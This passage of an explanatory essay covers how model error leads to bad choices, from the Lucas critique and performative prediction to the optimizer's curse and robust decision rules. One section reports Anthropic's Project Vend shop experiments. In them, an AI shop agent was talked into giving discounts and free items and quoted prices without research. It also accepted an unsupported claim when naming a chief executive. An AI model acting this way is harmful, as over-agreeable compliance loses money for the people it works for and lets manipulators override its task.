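where β measures how strongly businesses respond to a better local price, and θ is the local share of the variance in price surprises.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%. In a year when inflation is unexpectedly 4%, output is 1% above normal and unemployment falls. A government might conclude that 4% inflation produces 1% more output, and aim for 4% every year. Once businesses expect 4%, output and unemployment return to normal, but inflation stays at 4%. To get the extra 1% again, the government would need inflation of 6%.

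The strength of the response can change too. Suppose local and general price changes each account for half the variance in price surprises. If erratic policy triples the variance of the general part, the local share falls from a half to a quarter, and a surprise of a given size raises output by half as much as before.

These effects can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for investment that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five. Firms that know this will invest while it is available. He calculated that introducing the credit would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as an estimate that treated it as permanent would predict, though he thought a more realistic model would give a somewhat smaller figure.

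Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept refitting them and correcting for recent errors, so the models could follow gradual changes in behaviour. But this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of an untried policy. He thought governments could forecast people's responses only to policies that people understood, which is a reason to prefer announced rules to a series of unexplained decisions.

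The Lucas critique shows that a relation can break down, but not how quickly or by how much. Lucas expected most people to adapt slowly, and people with limited attention may ignore inflation while it is low. Keynesian economists who tested for such shifts in behaviour mostly attributed the rise in both inflation and unemployment in the 1970s to other causes. Lucas preferred models built on people's tastes and the available technology, which he thought policy would not change. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that these models have the same problem.

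### Forecasts that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) generalized the problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. The data then depend on which model the forecaster uses. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data that its use produces, so that refitting it changes nothing.

For example, suppose an agency publishes a forecast of how much the price of a crop will rise next season, in per cent, and the actual rise is

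outcome = a + b × forecast.

If merchants stock up when they expect a higher price, they push the price up and b is positive. If farmers respond by planting more, they push it down and b is negative. Each season, the agency takes the latest outcome as its next forecast. With a = 10 and a first forecast of 5, the forecasts are:

| Season | b = 0.5 | b = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
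| 3 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 18.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 19.5 | −3.6 |

Suppose the outcome equals 10 + b × the forecast, and refitting sets each new forecast to the previous outcome. When b is 0.5, the forecasts settle at 20, which is correct because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. When b is −1.5, a forecast of 4 would come true, since 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4, but the forecasts swing further above and below it each round. Each round multiplies the distance from the forecast that would come true by b, so refitting works only if b is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues similarly proved that, for a broad class of models, refitting leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

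The agency mistakenly leaves its own influence out of its model. If nothing else affected the price, it could correct the mistake after two seasons. Lowering the forecast from 5 to 2.5 raised the outcome from 2.5 to 6.25, which implies that b is −1.5 and that the right forecast is 4. Even without estimating b, the agency would approach 4 if it moved its forecast only a fifth of the way towards each new outcome.

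In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that influences like these make accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that there is often a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people respond to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the proof in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 100, and the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so the two must be equal for some forecast in that range.

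Real responses often jump, for example when a school helps only students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can deal with jumps by choosing between forecasts at random. Suppose an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. No single forecast is right, but if the forecaster picks at random between 50% and a figure slightly above it, the event happens about half the time, as forecast.

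### A forecast can come true and still be bad

That random forecast is accurate on average but gives almost no information about whether the event will happen. If we count the event as 1 and its absence as 0, the expected squared error is about 0.25, and no other forecast has a larger one. Forecasts of 0% and 100% each have an error of only 0.01, because the first makes the event almost certain not to happen and the second makes it almost certain to happen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by influencing the outcome steering, as opposed to learning. If the event is a bankruptcy, these two forecasts have very different consequences despite having the same error.

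Refitting doesn't prevent bad forecasts either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which refitting settles on the model with the greatest error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never give a reason to change them.

Perdomo and colleagues' main example is a bank that charges more interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group of borrowers would default 6% of the time at the low rate and 14% of the time at the high one, and the bank charges the high rate if it predicts more than 10%. A prediction of either 6% or 14% would come true. The borrowers would be much better off with the first, but a bank that started with the second would see defaults match its prediction and find nothing wrong. The bank is like the overconfident worker, whose decisions produced the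 results that confirmed their beliefs.

A forecast can also shape a whole market. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's finding that the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options "made itself true" because traders changed their behaviour when they used it.

Conversely, a forecast can be useful because it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the prediction turns out to be wrong. But the districts can't observe whether those students would have graduated anyway, which makes it harder to judge the model. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, found a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from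 it.

Goodhart's law, a related but separate idea, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts students' success partly from the number of books in their homes. The number is informative because families that value learning tend to own more books. If universities use the model for admissions, families may buy books to improve their children's chances, which would make the number less informative.

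Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it was supposed to measure, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast matches the outcome because the outcome moves toward it. Forecasts can also fail without anyone trying to manipulate them. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that drivers who follow a prediction that one road will be fastest can make that road congested.

### Knowledge that stays local

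Even a model that allowed for all these responses would need information about the people in it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no central authority could collect the information needed to plan an economy. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is sailing half empty this week or which machine is idle. Official statistics leave out these details because they group together items that differ in location and quality. By the time a planner had collected them, many would have changed.

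Hayek's alternative was to leave decisions to the people with local knowledge, who could rely on prices for information about everything else. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin or switch to substitutes, most of them without ever learning why the price rose. A price therefore works as a very simple model, reducing many facts to the one number that most buyers need.

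But prices leave out things that matter. The price of tin may not include the harm done by pollution from the mine. Hayek thought users of tin didn't need to know the cause of a shortage, but a manufacturer deciding whether to rebuild a factory to use another metal would want to know how long the shortage will last. Lucas's businesses make mistakes for a similar reason, because they can't tell from a single price whether other prices are rising too. Hayek acknowledged that markets adjust imperfectly, but claimed that they use dispersed knowledge better than a central planner could.

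Better computing weakens part of this argument. Companies can now track individual parcels and machines that the statistics of 1945 would have lumped together, and Hayek accepted that a single mind with all the facts could in principle find the best plan. Other parts of the problem are harder to solve with computers. People may not know what they would do in a situation until they are in it, and they may have reasons to hide what they do know. A factory manager who expects headquarters to base next year's quota on this year's reported capacity will be tempted to understate it, however much computing power headquarters has to process the report.

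### Making society fit the records

States have often dealt with their lack of local knowledge by making people and places easier to record. The political scientist James C. Scott called this legibility in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials who wanted to tax or conscript people introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. Scott argued that states first simplify society in their records and then change society to match those records.

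His opening example is scientific forestry, which developed in Prussia and Saxony in the late 18th century. Foresters wanted to predict how much timber a forest would yield, so their tables described it as a stock of standard trees. The tables left out most of what local people used, including grazing, firewood and medicinal plants. Later foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted trees of one species and one age in straight rows, often Norway spruce. The new forests were much easier to measure and manage, and the tables described them well.

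The first generation of trees grew well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. Later generations did worse, and Scott cites an estimate that yields fell by 20–30%. The foresters had removed plants, insects and birds that their model ignored but the trees depended on. Some of their successors put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace what was missing. A spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the foresters who planted the first generation never saw the second one fail.

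The forest shows that a simplification can look better after someone has remade the world to fit it, even though the facts it omits still matter. It doesn't show that states should keep fewer records. A health service needs comparable records of who fell ill and where to trace an epidemic, and a welfare office has to identify people to pay them. Scott accepted this, and cited the US Centers for Disease Control, whose network of hospitals helped it discover Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. He chose most of his cases because they failed, so we can't use them to judge how often such simplifications do more harm than good.

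### A shop run by Claude

Customers can also learn to exploit the agent that serves them. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 instructed to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Nearly all of them were Anthropic employees.

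The customers persuaded Claudius to give them many discount codes, and some got it to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount if 99% of its customers were staff, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

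The shop lost money. Its value dropped most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Claudius had been quoting prices for them without doing any research.

Claudius may have modelled its customers badly. They learned from each discount that asking worked, so its past sales became less useful for predicting what they would ask for next. Anthropic instead suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. In that case, a better model of the customers might not have been enough. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

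Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes what happened after the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had better tools for researching prices and tracking customers. Anthropic also told it to check costs and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare, even as it expanded to New York and London.

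Anthropic considered the checking procedure one of the most effective changes. A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite the second agent. It also noted that the two agents shared weaknesses because they used the same model.

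Anthropic made several changes and the customers' behavior changed too, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. Employees grew tired of asking for discounts and tried other tricks. One proposed a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim and, after more confusion, announced that a staff member was the new chief executive.

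Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal journalists test the system in their newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all of its stock. Both groups were trying to trick the agent, so it would probably have lost less money with ordinary customers. The Claude models in these tests are also much less capable than those available by the end of 2026.

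Andon Labs, which helped set up the experiment, has since tried a shop open to the public. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave a Claude-based agent $100,000, two human employees and a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. The shop sold snacks, candles and books. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a visit by the local news site SFGATE, which found no customers, nothing useful for sale and a business losing money fast.

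## How model error turns into bad choices, and what protects against it

Errors in an agent's model do harm when they change which option looks best. If they don't, the agent can still choose well. For example, a shop that overestimates demand for a drink by 10% is still right to stock it if the drink sells well.

Suppose an agent's estimate of each option's value is off by at most 5 points. If the best option leads the others by more than 10, it will still look best even if the agent underrates it by 5 and overrates a rival by 5. If the lead is smaller, the agent may pick the wrong option, but that option will be at most 10 points worse than the best one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that simulate what each option would lead to and then choose. The error can grow as the simulation gets longer.

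### How small errors add up

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved a result now called the simulation lemma. It limits how far off a plan's predicted value can be when the model is slightly wrong about each step.

Suppose a robot can earn up to one point per step, and its model's probabilities for each step are off by at most one percentage point. The argument runs as follows:

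1. Start a simulated robot and the real one in the same place. At each step, the error gives them at most a 1% chance of parting.
2. The chance that they have parted by step h is therefore at most 1 − 0.99ʰ, which is roughly 0.01 × h when h is small.
3. In the worst case, the simulated robot earns every point after they part and the real one earns none.
4. Adding up the possible errors over H steps gives about 0.01 × H²/2.

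A robot comparing two plans may overrate one and underrate the other, so a bad choice can cost up to twice as much. With an error of ε per step, the largest loss is roughly

ε × H².

| Steps | Points available | Chance of having parted by the end | Largest error in a plan's predicted score | Rough limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 39.5% | 10.9 | 25 |

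With five times as many steps, the possible loss is 25 times as large.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version for agents that value each later reward a little less, by a factor of γ per step. The error in a plan's predicted value is at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the model's average error in the situations that the simulated plan visits, so errors elsewhere don't affect the limit. But the limit can be too loose to be useful. If γ is 0.98, an average error of 0.01 gives a limit of 49 points, when the robot can earn at most 50 in total. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the lowest limit that always holds. It grows less than proportionally with the model's error, because once the simulated and real robots have diverged, later errors can't make them diverge again.

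These are worst cases, and many errors cancel out or make no difference. Still, some researchers who train agents inside a learned model simulate fewer than ten steps at a time to limit the problem, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The survey also describes a second source of error, which grows as the agent's plan departs from the behaviour that produced the model's data. The taxi network trained only on shortest routes had this problem with detours.

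An agent that needs only the final result could predict it without simulating each step. Its error then doesn't grow with the number of simulated steps, although the prediction may be less accurate to begin with. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) keeps the simulation but changes how the model learns, because better proofs can't remove the effect of the number of steps on the error.

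### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Errors can do harm even if they average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is right on average but has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will usually be one that is too high:

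| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the chosen one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that if each estimate is right on average, an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate doesn't, on average, underestimate its choice. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

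The curse is weaker when the options clearly differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, report results for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gaps equal one standard deviation of the error, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation mistake.) When the gaps are three times as large, it picks the best option 98% of the time and overestimates its value by only 0.07. Errors that affect every option alike also do less harm. A company that overestimates how much oil is in a field will overrate every plan for drilling it, but may still pick the best one.

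When all the options are equally good, the agent is disappointed but loses nothing. It can lose a lot if it also has an option it knows well. Suppose the known option is worth 1, and the agent compares it with untested options that are all worth 0:

| Untested options considered | Chance that one looks better than the known option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.82 |
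| 100 | Almost 100% | 1.00 |

Here, searching harder with the same model makes the agent worse off, because it doesn't reduce the model's errors and gives the agent more chances to find an option the model overrates.

If the untested options really differ in value, an agent that searches more of them gets a better option on average, but also overestimates it by more. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 10 will on average seem to be worth 2.18 and really be worth 1.09. For the best-looking of 100, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77.

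### Options an agent is better off without

An extra option can't harm an ideal agent, because the agent uses it only when doing so is worthwhile. But the economist Ronald Heiner argued in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983) that agents who make mistakes are often better off with fewer options.

Suppose an option is right for the situation with probability p. The agent uses it with probability r when it is right, gaining g, and with probability w when it is wrong, losing l. On average, having the option brings

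p × r × g − (1 − p) × w × l.

This is above zero only if

r/w > (l/g) × (1 − p)/p.

Heiner called this the reliability condition. For example, suppose 5% of a doctor's patients have a certain disease, and a treatment adds a year to the lives of patients who have it but takes a year from those who don't. The gain and loss are equal, so r/w has to be above 0.95/0.05 = 19. A doctor who treats 90% of the patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't has a ratio of only 9, and should not use the treatment. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctor would treat 45 of the 50 who have the disease, adding 45 years of life, and 95 of the 950 who don't, taking away 95 years.

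The treatment would be worth using if the doctor gave it to only 4% of patients without the disease, which would raise the ratio to 22.5. It would also be worth using if it added three years instead of one, because the ratio would then only have to be above 6.3.

An ideal doctor would reach the same conclusion by Bayes' rule. Only 45 of the 140 patients who seem to have the disease have it, or 32%, so the doctor would not treat on that evidence. Heiner's condition is useful for agents who can't count on doing this calculation correctly every time. But agents who follow it give up options that would sometimes help, including the 45 years that the treatment would have added for the patients who do have the disease.

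### Does uncertainty make behaviour more predictable?

Heiner concluded from this condition that greater uncertainty makes agents stick to a few rules, because fewer options pass the test. On this view, people are predictable because they can't optimise. A perfectly informed agent would adjust to every small change and seem erratic. Heiner thought this could explain why people respond slowly to rare shocks, and why businesses let money they have already spent influence their decisions.

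But Langlois (1986) pointed out in *Coherence and Flexibility* that stable conditions also make behaviour predictable. In 1991 Langlois and Thomas Miceli compared the two effects in a simple model. Suppose a street trader can bring sunglasses, umbrellas or snacks. Sunglasses earn 3 on a sunny day and nothing on a wet one, umbrellas earn 3 on a wet day and nothing on a sunny one, and snacks earn 2 in any weather.

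| Chance of sun | Trader's forecasts that are right | Always sunglasses | Follow the forecast | Always snacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 2.85 | 2.70 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 80% | 2.25 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

The trader does best to follow a fixed rule when the weather is very stable or very changeable, and to vary the stock when it is somewhere in between. In a very stable climate the rule is to sell sunglasses, a specialised choice, and in a very changeable one it is to sell snacks, a general choice that works in any weather.

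Heiner's effect appears only in the last row, and depends on his assumption that the trader's forecasts get worse as the weather becomes more changeable. If the forecasts were still right 80% of the time, following them would earn 2.40 there as well. Langlois and Miceli found that the agent may switch to a fixed rule and then back to varying its behaviour, depending on how quickly the forecasts get worse. So uncertainty can make agents rely more on fixed rules, but only when they can no longer respond to it well enough.

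Other agents are a major source of this uncertainty, and shared rules can reduce it. If everyone drives on the right, each driver gives up a little freedom but no longer has to guess which side the others will use. In Langlois and Miceli's model, predictable surroundings let an agent rely on specialised choices, which yield better results than general ones.

### How consistent AI systems are

To apply the reliability condition, an agent's owner needs to know how often the agent is right, and a single success is weak evidence of that.

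*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question several times.

The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success per group was enough, but only 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%, when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between these last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

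Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. This may be because further reasoning relies on the same misreading of the picture.

The exam overstates how often these models fail at easy questions in general, because each group is built from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries.

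AI agents are much less consistent at longer jobs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of completing a typical task 20 times in a row was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single attempts, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 46.9%, so most of its successes came from tasks it could do almost every time.

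Someone who runs Kimi K3 twenty times will probably get at least one correct result, but they still have to recognise it. If they pick the result that looks best, they may overestimate how good it is, an error known as the optimiser's curse.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy for the curse is to treat estimates with some scepticism and move them towards what the agent expected beforehand. If the agent expected an average value of 0, it should multiply each estimate by

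variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

In the search example where both variances were 1, this means halving every estimate. The estimate for the best-looking of 10 options then falls from 2.18 to 1.09, which is what that option is really worth on average.

Halving every estimate doesn't change which option looks best. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others, because it shrinks those more. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to a quarter of its size, or 0.75. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1/3 shrinks to three quarters of its size, or 1.5, so the second option becomes the better choice.

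Ben-Haim objects that the agent may have no way of knowing these probabilities. But the agent can sometimes work them out from the options as a group. For example, if the estimates have a variance of 2 and errors account for 1, differences in true value must account for the other 1. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler and a parallel paper from the following year both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn from a whole group in this way. This method works less well with only a few options, and it will undervalue an option that really is exceptional.

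### Preparing for bad cases

Other rules don't need precise probabilities. Suppose a farmer estimates that a new crop will yield 10 units, with a typical error of 4, and that a familiar crop will yield 7, with a typical error of 1.

A worst-case rule picks the option that does best under the least favourable model in some set. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an axiomatic basis for one such rule, in which an agent judges each act by its lowest expected utility across several probability distributions. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a related approach for agents that have one model but don't fully trust it. These agents also consider models close to their own, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

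If the farmer allows for up to half the typical error, the new crop's worst yield is 8 and the familiar crop's is 6.5, so the new crop is better. If the farmer allows for up to twice the typical error, the worst yields fall to 2 and 5, and the familiar crop is better. The choice therefore depends on which models the farmer considers, and a single absurdly pessimistic one can determine it. If the original estimates were right, planting the familiar crop yields 3 units less every season than planting the new one.

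Drechsler argues that disliking ambiguity can be rationally permissible, and shows how a related attitude, the dislike of not knowing what an option will lead to, makes people stick with the status quo if they see no such uncertainty in it. But the status quo can turn out badly too. A farmer's familiar crop, for example, can fail if it exhausts the soil.

Robust satisficing starts from what the agent needs instead of from a set of models. The agent picks the option whose estimate could be furthest off without the result falling short. For the farmer, robustness is

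(estimated yield − needed yield) / typical error.

If the family needs 5 units, this is 1.25 for the new crop and 2 for the familiar one, so the farmer should plant the familiar crop. If they need 6.5, it is 0.88 for the new crop and 0.5 for the familiar one, so the new crop is better. A farmer who demands the full estimated yield has no protection against error.

The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examined this rule for long-term policy, where precise probabilities are hard to justify. One of their concerns is that its appeal may come from hidden assumptions about probability. For example, if each of the farmer's crops has errors that follow a bell curve, with that crop's typical error as the standard deviation, the familiar crop has a 98% chance of meeting a need of 5 units and the new one has an 89% chance. Someone who rejected every assumption about probability would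 have less reason to prefer the familiar crop. The rule also gives no credit for exceeding the requirement, and it works best when the requirement is clear, such as the amount of food a family needs.

### Keeping options open, looking again and asking others

An agent can also put off the decision until it knows more. Suppose a new crop is equally likely to yield 10 or 2, an average of 6, while the familiar one always yields 7. A farmer with ten fields could try the new crop in one of them for a season, giving up 1 unit on average. If it does well, the farmer can plant it everywhere and gain 3 units per field each season. Over nine more seasons, that is 270 units, or 135 on average, since the trial has an even chance of failing. This works only if one season is enough to judge the crop and the farmer can easily switch. People can't test retirement savings plans this way.

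Langlois and Miceli treat paying for information as another general-purpose choice. If the street trader could buy a perfect forecast for 0.5, they would earn 2.5 in any weather. This is better than every alternative in the two more changeable climates, but worse than always bringing sunglasses in the stable one.

Checking the world more often keeps errors from building up. If the robot checks where it really is every ten steps and plans again from there, its predictions for 50 steps are off by at most about 2.7 points in total, compared with 10.9 if it never checks. But a robot that plans only ten steps ahead can miss what happens later. According to the big world hypothesis, agents may have to keep relearning in any case, but like the overconfident worker, an agent may keep learning from evidence that its own mistakes produced.

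Asking others can reduce errors too. If an agent choosing among ten equally good options averages the estimates of four advisers with independent errors, its overestimate falls from 1.54 to 0.77. If the advisers share half of their error variance, it falls only to 1.22, and adding more such advisers could not bring it below 1.09. The two AI agents in Anthropic's shop were poor checks on each other because they shared errors. Consulting advisers also takes time, and they may have interests of their own.

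### Doesn't caution depend on a model too?

Each of these protections relies on the agent's beliefs about how much the options vary, which models to take seriously, how large a typical error is, whether it can reverse a trial, or whether its advisers make the same mistakes. If its model is bad, these beliefs may be wrong as well.

A protection can still work when the beliefs behind it are only roughly right. The farmer whose family needs 5 units should plant the familiar crop as long as the new crop's typical error is more than 2.5 times the familiar crop's. The farmer estimated the ratio at 4, but the choice would still be right if the true ratio were 3 or 10.

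An agent can also correct its estimates without knowing what is wrong with its model. If a company's last twenty projects brought in half of what it had predicted, it makes sense to halve the prediction for a similar project. This doesn't help when false beliefs produce results that confirm them, as they did for the overconfident worker.

Caution about one option can mean taking a risk with another. A doctor who stops using a treatment leaves some patients without help they need, and a farmer who avoids a new crop still relies on the old one. Avoiding the uncertain option is good advice only if the agent can tell which option is uncertain.

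These methods also differ in how well they handle possibilities the agent has never thought of. A worst-case rule offers no deliberate protection against a danger missing from every model in its set. A store of grain can help a farmer through a drought, a fire or a crop disease that nobody has heard of, but keeping it reduces the farmer's income even in years when nothing goes wrong.
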